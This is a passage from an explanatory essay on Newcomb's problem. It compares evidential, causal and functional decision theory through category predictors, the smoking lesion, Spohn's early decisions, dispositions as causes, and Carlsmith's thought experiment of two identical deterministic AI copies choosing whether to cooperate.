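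Neal calculates how confident a chooser in this position should be that the prediction is right. In his example, there are two groups, R is 0.7, and she starts by treating all one-boxing rates as equally likely. If the groups are the same size, her probability that the prediction is right is exactly 0.7, whichever group she is in. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, it is about 0.72 in the larger group and 0.63 in the smaller. He also proves, more generally, that if nothing she knows beforehand distinguishes one group from another, learning the name of her own group leaves the probability at R.

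Other private knowledge works in a similar way. The chooser might know that she has read Nozick's paper, or that she got a headache while deliberating, facts the predictor doesn't use. In one of Neal's examples, with R again 0.7, the probability stays at 0.7 if half the population shares her trait but falls to 0.56 if only a fifth does, because the predictor's overall record is weaker evidence about a minority. The former intelligence officer worries about this in her own case, and so might someone who thinks of a clever new argument for two-boxing and doubts that anybody could have foreseen it from her category. The predictor can make such doubts less likely by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that what seems unusual to the chooser may be common in her group.

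Neal sees private knowledge as the biggest threat to his condition, but the two theories can disagree even when the condition fails. EDT favors one box whenever P(C | one box and B) and P(C | both boxes and B) add up to more than 1.001. For the woman whose probability has fallen to 0.56, the EDT values are still about $562,000 for one box and $439,000 for both. In the most lopsided case that Neal tabulates, the chooser has definite opinions about how the groups behave, and her two probabilities are 0.77 and 0.29. One box still has the higher EDT value, at $769,000 compared with $714,000 for both. The theories agree about someone who knows her group and its p because her two probabilities add up to exactly 1. Ordinary self-knowledge is less complete and usually leaves some of the correlation in place. With a prize this large, even a very small correlation is enough for EDT to favor one box.

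### An experiment with a program that didn't exist

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested a predictor of this kind on 40 participants in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). The participants had just answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, games in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. A person's category was thus the pattern of her earlier answers. Box A held 20 points and box B held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters said that 92% of people who had taken only box B so far had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had taken both boxes. In the experiment, 65% of participants took only box B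 and 35% took both.

There was no such program, but when Shafir and Tversky looked at the answers afterwards, they found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They had picked the rule to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. Still, it makes it more believable that a category predictor could beat chance, as Neal claims.

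Neal doesn't think the participants faced a true Newcomb problem. The announced accuracy was 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, which he considers a minor departure from that problem. It was also a lie, though the participants seem to have believed it. The whole prize was worth about a dollar, so some of them may have cared about something other than the money, and few had much reason to examine what they had heard. The session lasted about 40 minutes, which left little time to deliberate. It is also unclear whether they had good reason to think the program's record applied to them in particular.

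Ahmed reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He suspects that the participants thought the program was detecting their initial inclinations. If so, they could notice those inclinations themselves, the tickle defence would apply, and they should have taken both boxes under EDT too. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little evidence that the participants thought the program worked this way. Either way, the 65% shows how people respond to the problem casually, and it is weak evidence of what they would do after thinking hard with a million dollars at stake.

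Shafir and Tversky thought that people who take one box from such a predictor are making a mistake. They appealed to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* states this way: if you would prefer x to y knowing that an event had occurred, and also knowing that it hadn't, you should prefer x when you don't know. In their Prisoner's Dilemmas, some players refused to cooperate when they knew the other player's choice, whatever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though they could influence something already settled, even if they wouldn't say they believe they can.

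This may well describe some one-boxers, but uncertainty can't be confusing them in quite the way that *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests. The people in that paper have one reason to accept an option if an event occurs and a different reason if it doesn't, so they lack a clear reason to accept it while they are uncertain. In Newcomb's problem, the reason to take both boxes is the same in either case, an extra $1,000. Someone who takes only one box may simply think that the evidence her choice provides is a better reason.

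### One prediction for everybody

The thought that the predictor has examined *you* may be part of what makes one-boxing attractive. Neal removes it in what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, such as all the adults in Toronto. Let q be the proportion of them who would take one box. If q is more than half, the predictor puts the million in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise in nobody's. You know how large the majority is but not which choice it favours, so q is either R or 1 − R. If you think these equally likely, and regard yourself as a typical Torontonian who will take one box with probability q, then Bayes' theorem gives

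P(q = R | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, the probability that most people take both is R. With R at 0.8, the EDT values are $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, so EDT and CDT disagree just as they do in the standard problem.

But one-boxers can no longer say that they end up richer. Everyone in Toronto finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers expected to be rich and two-boxers to be poor only because each person treated their own choice as evidence of what most people would do.

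An evidentialist can revive the argument by considering more than one population. Suppose two cities have 1,000 people each, with q at 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. The 800 one-boxers in the first city get $1,000,000 each and the 200 in the second get nothing, so one-boxers average $800,000. Two-boxers average $201,000. Neal accepts a similar point about Prisoner's Dilemmas, where cooperators can do better on average if the players come from several groups and each plays against a member of their own group. He answers that nobody controls which group they belong to. He could say the same about the cities, but that would only satisfy someone who already thinks control is what matters.

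The two cities show how little the impersonal problem differs from the standard one. A category predictor in effect runs a separate impersonal problem for each group, since everyone in a group has the same chance of the million whatever they choose. In the earlier example, the 40 one-boxers and the 760 two-boxers in the first group all had a chance of 13.9%. One-boxers did better overall only because most of them were in the second group. So it is hard to see why anyone who would take both boxes in Toronto should take one from a predictor who uses several categories. An evidentialist can use the same comparison to argue for taking one box in both cases.

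It is less clear what someone who follows functional decision theory (FDT) should do. FDT's defenders usually assume that the predictor has an accurate model of the chooser, so a change in what her procedure recommends would also change the prediction. A predictor who looks up her birthplace has no such model. Neal suggests that FDT may then recommend two boxes, in which case its followers do no better than causal theorists. It might instead recommend one box, because the people whose choices the predictor studied had decision procedures too. He finds this argument extravagant, and the argument would help only if many of those people had used a procedure like hers.

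### Not knowing what the common cause is

Neal concludes that you should take both boxes from any predictor who relies on categories. He starts from the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that you should smoke, and tries to extend that judgement in stages. He first considers a lesion that changes how people decide rather than what they want, the kind that posed a problem for the tickle defence. Such a lesion can be a common cause of smoking and cancer only if it can alter a person's thinking. Neal says that few people have experienced anything like this, but that strokes and brain injuries show it is possible.

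He would still smoke, and he compares the case to a more ordinary one. Suppose you noticed that people who make what you regard as good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, perhaps because some gene affects both decision-making and cancer risk. You would hardly try to protect yourself by making decisions you thought were bad, and it isn't obvious that you could.

Ahmed calls a lesion of this sort absurd. He argues that any realistic lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard of its connection with cancer. EDT and CDT give the same advice to those who haven't heard of the connection, so the lesion can't work by changing which theory people follow. Neal replies that in his version everyone has heard of the connection. He also points out that Ahmed reasons differently about Prisoner's Dilemmas, where he allows that two players might share a mechanism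 of deliberation and that neither could tell what it would produce except by deciding. Each player's choice would then remain evidence about the other's, however well she knew her own desires. If a shared mechanism can link choices in this way, a lesion that affects the mechanism doesn't seem absurd.

The influence of groups is much harder to picture. You and other Torontonians might have been influenced by the climate, by shared genes, or by a book that several of you bought at the same shop. Neal also imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have all read *Peer Gynt*, while the Italians are mostly Catholic and have all read *The Divine Comedy*. You have only a vague idea of how any of this works. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling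 scores, and *The Divine Comedy* may incline its readers toward taking one box or away from it.

Neal argues that if you knew exactly how your background was connected with the prediction, it would be clear that you should take both boxes, whatever the connection was. He concludes that not knowing the connection is no reason to take one box. He thinks people resist this because they can easily imagine having or not having a lesion, but can't consider all the ways a town might have shaped them.

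This argument has a gap, because you could know exactly how the causes work without knowing how they apply to you. Suppose you discovered that everything depended on whether a person was of Norwegian or Italian descent, and that the predictor expected only Italians to one-box, but you were adopted and didn't know which you were. Your choice would still be evidence about the box, so on EDT you would still take one. The two theories agree only when you also learn your own descent, so their disagreement doesn't really depend on how complex the causes are. An evidentialist who fully understood the causes at work in the town could still disagree with Neal.

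Ahmed has an answer for the case in which she does learn her own position. He gave it in reply to John Pollock, who had used a genetic test to argue for two-boxing. Ahmed holds that she faces a different problem once she has the information, because her act is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. It can therefore be rational to take one box before she learns her position and both boxes afterwards. He says it would "beg the question against EDT" to assume that this change matters only if she also learns something about what her act causes.

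This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the sure-thing principle alone. Everybody has to restrict that principle somehow, or the student from the first section could use it to prove that he shouldn't study. Causal theorists restrict it to events that the act doesn't influence, and evidentialists to events that the act isn't evidence about. Your group meets the first restriction but not the second, and the principle doesn't determine which restriction is right.

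This answer has a drawback for the evidentialist, however. Suppose that in the example with two groups, someone offers to tell you your group for free after the boxes are filled. If you accept, you will take both boxes whatever you hear, and your expected payoff is 0.8 × $140,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000, or about $312,000. If you refuse, you will take one box, which has an EDT value of $770,000. So on EDT you should turn down free information, and even be willing to pay up to about $458,000 not to hear it, provided that accepting or refusing the offer isn't itself evidence about your group.

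Neal says that someone who follows EDT would apparently pay to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke regardless, which he calls clearly irrational. With the figures used earlier for the smoking lesion, she would instead pay to avoid the test, since abstaining without it is worth −0.7 to her, while taking it for free and then smoking is worth −1. This correction doesn't weaken his complaint, because paying to stay ignorant looks at least as strange as paying for information that won't affect what you do. An evidentialist can say that ignorance is valuable here because abstaining would be very good news only if she hasn't taken the test. A causal theorist will answer that the news is about a group she has belonged to all along.

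## A predictor who reads character

A predictor can learn little about how you think from your birthplace. Suppose the predictor instead interviews you at length and judges your character: how far you trust statistics, whether you keep your resolutions, and whether you could walk away from $1,000 lying on a table. Traits like these could clearly influence a choice, and some philosophers have concluded that you should take one box if the predictor bases its prediction on them.

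### Psychological make-up as a common cause

Viger and colleagues, who wrote the game-show story, agree that you should take both boxes if Cassandra was right 99% of the time by luck, because her record would then be no guide to the next contestant. They therefore assume that her success isn't luck. Some causal process must lead from a contestant's state at the interview to her final choice, and it must leave signs that Cassandra can read, even if the contestant can't.

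They call a person rational when her beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit with one another and with the evidence. A choice is rational if her reasons for it fit with all of these, so it makes no sense to call a choice rational or irrational in isolation. This makes rational people fairly predictable. Someone with left-wing views, for example, will probably support a gun register. Likewise, a contestant's psychological make-up very reliably determines what she will do and, through Cassandra's prediction, what is in the box. They think the argument for taking both boxes is wrong to treat the choice and the money as independent, because this common cause links them.

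Their main analogy is a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the follow-through begins, yet golfers who don't follow through hit bad shots, because the whole swing is one movement. A golfer who stops early to spare a sore shoulder, reasoning that the ball has already gone well or badly by then, will hit one bad shot after another. Viger and colleagues think a decision is also an extended process, which starts by the time of the interview and ends when the contestant takes one box or two. Someone who isn't going to follow through by leaving the $1,000 won't make the right impression on Cassandra.

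The analogy works for a golfer who plans to stop, because her plan affects how she swings. But if she swings normally and first feels the pain when the ball is in the air, stopping doesn't affect the shot. A contestant who first thinks of taking both boxes after Cassandra has filled them seems to be in the same position, unless something in her was already leading her to that thought. Even then, it has already affected the prediction, and resisting the thought won't change that.

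Causal theorists can accept that character is a common cause. In the smoking lesion case, they accept that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and they still recommend smoking. To reach a different conclusion here, Viger and colleagues need a claim about what would have happened if a woman who took one box and won the million had taken both. Causal theorists say she would have left with $1,001,000, but Viger and colleagues say $1,000, because a woman who chose differently would have had a different make-up, and Cassandra would have noticed.

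Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking, because it revises the past to fit an imagined change in the present. David Lewis thought that we normally keep the past as it was and imagine a tiny miracle just before the choice. Viger and colleagues object that such a miracle would make a committed one-boxer act against her own psychological history, and therefore irrationally. They also pose a dilemma that Terence Horgan had anticipated. Either the miracle doesn't affect the prediction, and Cassandra gets this contestant wrong, which conflicts with her stipulated record, or it does, and the box is empty.

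This dilemma is weak when the predictor is right 99% of the time, since she is wrong about one contestant in a hundred and the imagined woman could be that one. People can also act out of character for a good reason, such as an argument they hadn't heard before.

Two of Viger and colleagues' variations help show where the disagreement lies. In one, the contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra has never met plays instead. Everyone agrees that the friend should take both boxes, and Viger and colleagues count it as a strength of their view that it can treat the friend and the contestant differently. In the other, lifting the lid of the transparent box opens a trap door 99% of the time, and the million drops out of reach. They suspect that few two-boxers would touch the $1,000, and they think the original problem is much closer to this one than two-boxers admit. But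 in this variation taking the $1,000 causes the contestant to lose the million, so even CDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

A third variation, from Gibbard and Harper, lets the player look into the opaque box before deciding about the $1,000. She could then have one of four characters: she always leaves the $1,000, always takes it, takes it only if the million is missing, or takes it only if the million is there. Viger and colleagues call the last kind of player a defier. Cassandra can never be right about a defier, who does the opposite of whatever Cassandra predicts, and they think this makes the game inconsistent with Cassandra's record. If there are few enough defiers, however, they say that the best strategy is still to leave the $1,000, even when the player can see the million. This goes further than EDT, which recommends taking the $1,000 once the player can see what is in the other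 box. A causal theorist would agree that always leaving the $1,000 is an excellent character to have at the interview, but would deny that this gives anyone a reason to leave the money afterwards.

Viger and colleagues say they aren't defending an evidence-based theory, but they accept that the final choice only reveals the player's nature, and neither puts the million in the box nor makes her the type of person Cassandra took her for. For someone already facing the boxes, that sounds like an evidential reason. For a causal reason, they need part of the decision to have happened before the prediction.

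### A decision that comes before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to show how that could be. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 and still accepts CDT, but he came to doubt the usual diagram, in which a single point stands for both deciding and acting. He uses "decision" to mean the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. A decision in this sense normally comes before the act, and it can have effects that don't pass through the act.

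Spohn illustrates this with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment depends only on what it finds. By noon you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Spohn answers that this assumes you will decide at noon, whereas the scientist asked you to decide before midnight. A decision made by then influences both the scan and what you do tomorrow. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, and that at noon you should do so without reconsidering.

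He also changes the smoking lesion case so that the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. The desire would then be a common cause of smoking and cancer, and a rational person who knew this wouldn't have the desire, so she wouldn't smoke. This assumes that people have some rational control over their desires, which is doubtful for a craving but more plausible for an intention.

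One can describe Newcomb's problem in either way. If the predictor reads a character that was there before you decided anything, the decision comes after the agent type:

```
                +-->  Decision    -->  Choice
Agent type  ----+
                +-->  Prediction  -->  Opaque box
```

If you acquired the character by deciding, the decision comes before it:

```
                                +-->  Choice
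Decision  -->  Agent type  -----+
                                +-->  Prediction  -->  Opaque box
```

Spohn's own graph of the early decision has no separate node for the type. Its arrows run directly from the decision to the choice and to the prediction. The type is the settled commitment that the decision produces, and the predictor reads that commitment.

CDT's recommendation depends on which diagram is right. If the decision comes after the type, it doesn't affect the prediction, so deciding on both boxes is worth $1,000 more. But a decision that comes before the type influences what the predictor finds. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and you do what you decided, deciding on one box is then worth $900,000 and deciding on both is worth $101,000. These match the earlier EDT figures, but here they are ordinary causal values. A two-boxer can accept all of this and ask which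 diagram describes someone who first hears about the game when the boxes are already full.

Spohn says that such a person may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. He compares the commitment to a belief you have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa. He admits that it sounds strange to have decided something without considering it, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

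Neal objects to this part and to the extended process that Viger and colleagues describe. He thinks both seem to contradict the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different one. In his version of the problem, people must have time to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. If they could think only before then, their thinking might influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might no longer disagree. He also rejects a proposal to build a predictor from brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, because nobody can deliberate in less than half a second.

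Spohn's definition of a decision provides a partial answer. In his sense, someone who has decided has also resolved not to reopen the question. He considers a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. An observer may say that she decided twice, but she couldn't have expected the second decision while making the first, because if she had left the matter open, she wouldn't yet have decided. So anyone who has really decided on one box before the examination doesn't expect to reconsider when she sees the boxes.

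But this makes early decisions rarer than Spohn needs. A woman who sits down in front of the boxes and honestly wonders what to do hasn't decided in his sense, so the diagram with the later decision applies to her and CDT recommends both boxes. Spohn's own case is awkward for him, because a predictor who examined him in 1990 would have found a committed two-boxer, but he later changed his mind in response to arguments for taking one box. He could say that he was never fully committed, but it is hard to see how he could have known that in 1990.

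Viger and colleagues suggest what they call a friendly amendment, which replaces Spohn's early decision with the first stage of a long process in which a person may change her mind several times. This accommodates Neal's point, since the predictor may foresee the changes, but it weakens the causal argument because only the stages before the prediction can influence the prediction. If she is at a later stage and could still choose either option, CDT takes the earlier stages as given and recommends taking both boxes.

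Spohn also shows how an early decision would appear in a diagram that leaves it out. When you delete a common cause from a diagram, its two effects remain correlated, and his general rule is to record this with an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the choice. But in a diagram for someone deliberating, he follows causal theorists in deleting all arrows into the act, which would remove the correlation. He therefore draws a "shadow arrow" from the choice to the prediction, and insists that it represents the influence of the omitted decision, not backward causation. The arrow seems harmless if there was an early decision, but it is no reason to think there was one. Poellinger's *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn and also argues for taking one box, using causal diagrams supplemented with non-causal knowledge,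 which Poellinger considers closer to Nozick's story.

According to a recent proposal about perfect predictors, the whole dispute comes from placing the decision at the wrong time. On this view, once something has settled all of a person's later acts, she has no decisions left to make, and when she picks up a box she is only carrying out an earlier decision. This explains why people agree about some variations. If you had to submit a computer program to choose for you, and a programmer read it before filling the boxes, both camps would tell you to submit one that takes a single box. If the predictor had foreseen only what you would do on your own, and you then let two friends choose for you, both camps would tell your friends to take both boxes.

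The proposal is right that the advice depends on when the decision takes place. But it doesn't apply to a predictor who is right 90% of the time, because nothing need have settled the choice in advance. It also implies that if the laws of nature and the distant past settle everything people do, nobody ever makes a decision, not even the one that was supposed to come before the brain scan. Yet the woman in front of the boxes still has to think about what to do, and her choice still depends on that thinking.

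### Whether being a one-boxer can cause one-boxing

Both diagrams show the agent type influencing the choice. The common explanation that someone took one box because she is a one-boxer can sound like the one Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for properties such as fragility, solubility and the power to induce sleep. To say that something has a disposition is to say what it would do in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, would break if you dropped it. Being a one-boxer seems to be a disposition too, since a one-boxer would take one box if she faced Newcomb's problem. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued that dispositions are causally inactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions gives their reasoning, which for a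 fragile glass goes roughly as follows.

1. The glass's fragility has a causal basis, some property that makes it break when something strikes it.
2. The fragility is distinct from this basis, because other fragile things have other bases. Some have an irregular atomic structure and others have weak bonds between their molecules.
3. As far as the properties of the glass are concerned, the basis is enough to explain why it broke.
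4. So there is nothing left for its fragility to do.

Similarly, people could be one-boxers for very different reasons. One woman reasons as EDT recommends, another thinks it greedy to take both boxes, and a third always copies whoever won last time. If each woman's state of mind fully explains her choice, the fact that she is a one-boxer seems to add nothing to the explanation.

David Armstrong rejected step 2. He held that fragility is the underlying structure, which we pick out by its effects because we may not know what it is. On this view, being a one-boxer is one state in the evidential reasoner and a different state in the woman who dislikes greed, and in each case that state causes the choice. Jonathan Schaffer rejected an assumption behind step 4, that an effect can't have two sufficient causes at once. He pointed out that when a big rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would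 have been enough to break it. The encyclopedia also reports that Jennifer McKitrick surveyed several accounts of what makes a property causally relevant and found that the most plausible ones gave no clear reason to exclude dispositions.

In *The Material Mind*, Kistler answers Molière's joke. Although it is true by definition that opium with a dormitive virtue generally puts people to sleep, it isn't true by definition that a particular smoker fell asleep last night because of the opium. She might have taken an antidote and stayed awake, or dozed off for some other reason. Similarly, a fragile vase can survive a fall onto a floor mounted on springs. Since a disposition doesn't guarantee its effect, we learn something when we are told that it produced the effect on a particular occasion. Kistler also argues that a mental disposition can belong to the whole person and be a cause in its own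 right, without being identical to any microscopic property of her brain.

These replies work if "one-boxer" means someone who is inclined to take one box. Such a person might still take both, perhaps because a friend talks her into it on the way in. But some people use "one-boxer" to mean someone who will in fact take one box in this problem. Nothing could then prevent a one-boxer from taking one box, because if she took both, she wouldn't have been a one-boxer. In this sense the word only redescribes her choice, so it can't name a cause of it. The category is deterministic only by definition. A predictor couldn't detect it directly, and would have to infer her choice from something that exists at the time of the examination, such as a belief or a habit.

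A type can instead be defined by the mental states that lead to the choice, such as trusting statistical evidence about oneself, caring little about an extra $1,000, or working out values as EDT recommends. These states can cause a choice in the ordinary way, by giving a person her reasons. They can also fail to cause it, and a predictor who relied on them would then make a mistake.

The difference matters in arguments like one from the online discussion *Why one-box?*, where a participant says that nobody can make a decision inconsistent with her own agent type. If the type is defined by the choice, this is trivially true and doesn't show that anything forced her choice. If the type is defined by mental states, it is a claim about psychology and may well be false, even if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

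Defining a type by mental states also means that a chooser who knows her type still has something to decide. If she knows only that she tends to trust statistics, she may have to think before she finds out whether this tendency will lead her to take one box.

### Types as treatments

Statisticians have a different worry about treating what a person is like as a cause. In 1986 Paul Holland published a motto he had made up with Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that, under this motto, you can study the effect of something only if you can describe a hypothetical intervention that would change it, even if physical or ethical obstacles prevent anyone from carrying it out. Holland later wrote, in a line quoted in *Causes*, that "causes are experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".

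The effect of a drug on a patient is the difference between what happens if she takes it and what happens if she doesn't. To define the effect of her race in the same way, you would have to say what would have happened if she had been of another race. If race is essential to who she is, there is no such fact, since anyone of another race would have been someone else. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list this problem of manipulation and two others: race is unstable, and because people have it from birth, almost everything a researcher could measure about them comes after it.

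The computer scientist Judea Pearl replied in 2018 that one can define the effect of race, sex or obesity without being able to manipulate it. Sean Lewis (2026) summarises the reply in *Non-Manipulable Causes*. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others, and do(X) sets a variable in the model whether or not anyone could set it in the world. So sex can be a cause of wages even though no experimenter can assign it. This answers the worry only if the model is right about what would change along with sex. In *Causation and Manipulation III*, Elwert complains that some researchers take Holland's rule so far that they deny marriage and divorce are causes, because no experimenter controls who marries. He thinks that for marriage to count as a cause, at most some couples need to be close to indifferent, so that they could easily have gone the other way.

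Sen and Wasow's "Race as a Bundle of Sticks" suggests a way to make progress without settling the general question. Researchers can separate race into parts, such as skin colour and how other people perceive it, and run experiments on some of them. They could study character the same way. Nobody could replace a woman's entire character and ask what the same woman would then have done, but a teacher could change her views about evidence or train her to keep resolutions. An experimenter could then find out which traits influence the choice and which the predictor notices. Only traits that do both are common causes of the choice and the prediction. No such experiment is possible on a type defined by the choice, because the only way to change whether she will take one box is to get her to choose differently.

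So an agent type made up of beliefs and habits passes even Holland's test. In an imagined group of 100 people, 30 would take one box and 70 would take both. A course on EDT would change these numbers to 80 and 20. The predictor correctly reads the inclinations of 90% of the people at the examination, and doesn't foresee a later course.

| | People who find the million | People who take both boxes | Average winnings |
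|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 34 | 70 | $340,700 |
| Course before the examination | 74 | 20 | $740,200 |
| Course after the examination | 34 | 20 | $340,200 |

The course changes what people choose no matter when they take it, so their type does influence their choices. But it changes what is in the boxes only if they take it before the examination. If they take it afterwards, it costs them $500 each on average, because 50 more people leave the $1,000 behind. A causal theorist who knew about the game in time would take the course before the examination and avoid it afterwards.

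She would also agree that one-boxers win more. In *Why one-box?*, the defender of two-boxing attributes the million to the winner's type at the time of the prediction, and attributes to her decision only what it causes, at most the extra $1,000. Another participant asks why anyone should care about decisions in this narrow sense, and imagines that the predictor will spare your daughter's life instead of paying a million. The two-boxer answers that your daughter's fate depends on the type you had when the predictor examined you, which you can no longer change.

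Raising the stakes gives people a much stronger reason to take the early course, but it doesn't give the late course any influence over the predictor. A causal theorist who took the early course and was fully persuaded by it would leave the $1,000 behind, which she would once have called a mistake, and would probably go home with the million.

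## Identical programs and shared nationality

A predictor who judges someone's character will sometimes be wrong, because people act out of character. But two copies of a deterministic program given the same input always produce the same output. Carlsmith bases his main case against CDT on such a pair in *Can you control the past?* (2021).

You are a deterministic AI system, and you want money only for yourself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and put each of you in a simulated room with the same whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 (cooperate) or take $1,000 for yourself (defect). Your winnings are:

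| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. The argument for defecting is also the same as the argument for taking both boxes. Your choice has no effect on the copy's, and you get $1,000 more by defecting whatever the copy does.

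But only two of the four results are possible. The copies start in the same state, receive the same input and go through the same steps, so they must make the same choice. They don't need to exchange a signal. Carlsmith allows the rooms to be so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late for one choice to affect the other.

The program is a common cause of both choices, and it is a deterministic category in the strict sense. Knowing about the program helps the chooser much less than knowing about a lesion. Once Cheryl had her blood test, her choice stopped being evidence about her migraine. But a copy could read the whole program and still not know which button it will lead her to press. To find out, she would have to work through the program, which is what she does when she deliberates. She therefore can't know enough to screen off her choice from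 her copy's until she has chosen.

Carlsmith also objects to the numbers CDT uses. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that her copy will defect. Under CDT, defecting is then worth $11,000 and cooperating $10,000. Yet if she cooperates she will get $1,000,000, so she shouldn't expect $10,000. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 measures how she would fare if she cooperated and the copy's choice, whatever it is, stayed the same, rather than predicting what she will get. But this is a strange thing to measure when the copy's choice can't stay the same unless hers does too.

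Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees with the causal theorist that rational twins confess. In his version, twins who both confess to a crime serve five years each, and twins who both stay silent serve one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. He says this is simply a case where irrational people do better, though silence would be rational if each twin cared about the other's sentence as much as her own. Carlsmith's copies care only about themselves, but Carlsmith doesn't think their situation rewards irrationality, because nobody has inspected them and given better options to one type. He thinks the argument for cooperating is as direct as any other argument about what to do, and that it works equally well before and after the copying.

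### Whether one copy controls the other

Carlsmith suggests an experiment in which you make words appear on your copy's whiteboard by writing them on your own. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail. He says that you control what your copy writes, but that this is different from changing it. You can't switch the copy's choice from one thing to another, as you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice. But in a deterministic world you can't change the future in that sense either, and people still control whether they have a sandwich for lunch.

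The word "control" still suggests too much. A driver controls a car without being controlled by it, but the relation between the copies is symmetric. Carlsmith recognizes this and says that each is the other's puppet, or more accurately that neither is a puppet. The intervention test also counts against the word. Suppose your program had settled on cooperating, but a fault in your machine then made your arm press the button for defecting. Your copy would still cooperate. If a programmer had edited the program before copying it, however, both of you might have chosen differently. So the two rooms share the result of the program's reasoning, while the movement of your arm affects only one of them.

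It seems more accurate to say that your choice *settles* what the copy does, because given how you both came about, only one choice by the copy is consistent with yours. The theories disagree about whether to count what a choice settles as well as what it causes.

Carlsmith doesn't think the copies have to be perfect for this to matter. If you wear a blue hat and your copy a red one, or the copying introduces small errors, you may no longer be able to dictate the exact words on the other whiteboard. But your choices of button will probably still match, and he thinks you should take that into account.

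### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that a chooser should decide about the result of the reasoning and let the arm follow. On FDT, she treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would have the best results. They write the three theories as formulas:

```
EDT:  pick the a with the highest  E( V | x, Act = a )
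CDT:  pick the a with the highest  E( V | x, do(Act = a) )
FDT:  pick the a with the highest  E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )
```

Here E is an expected value, V is how good the outcome is, x is what she has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. Unlike a CDT agent, she intervenes on the output of the function FDT for her own P, G and x, rather than on her act, and she doesn't condition on what she has observed. Her observations matter only because they determine which output she intervenes on.

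Facing her copy, she reasons that if this function outputs "cooperate", both of them cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, and that if it outputs "defect", she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, where a 99% accurate predictor has modelled her reasoning, the same method gives an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the copies *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function in this sense. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can infer what the other shows, though neither affects the other. Suppose both calculators also happen to be pink. If one had been green, the other would still have been pink, so their colours don't depend on each other in this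 way. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence, as when a clerk writes down whatever one of the calculators shows.

A follower of FDT therefore takes account of only some of the correlations that don't run through her act. She takes one box because a prediction based on a model of her reasoning depends on the function she computes, but she also smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking which binding promises a causal theorist would accept. She would gladly accept one to take one box if it took effect before the predictor made its prediction. But she would refuse one never to smoke, even if it took effect before any cancer developed, because keeping it wouldn't improve her chances of avoiding cancer.

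However, if the function outputs "cooperate" for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, just as 6288 + 1048 makes 7336. To consider defecting, a chooser who follows FDT must therefore suppose a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that anything follows from such a falsehood. It would then be true both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two boxes and that it would contain a million. He wonders why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this problem, which is at least possible. This avoids the contradiction but leaves the harder question of what else she should imagine to be different if she were that kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't yet explain how to discover such dependencies from observation, and they consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

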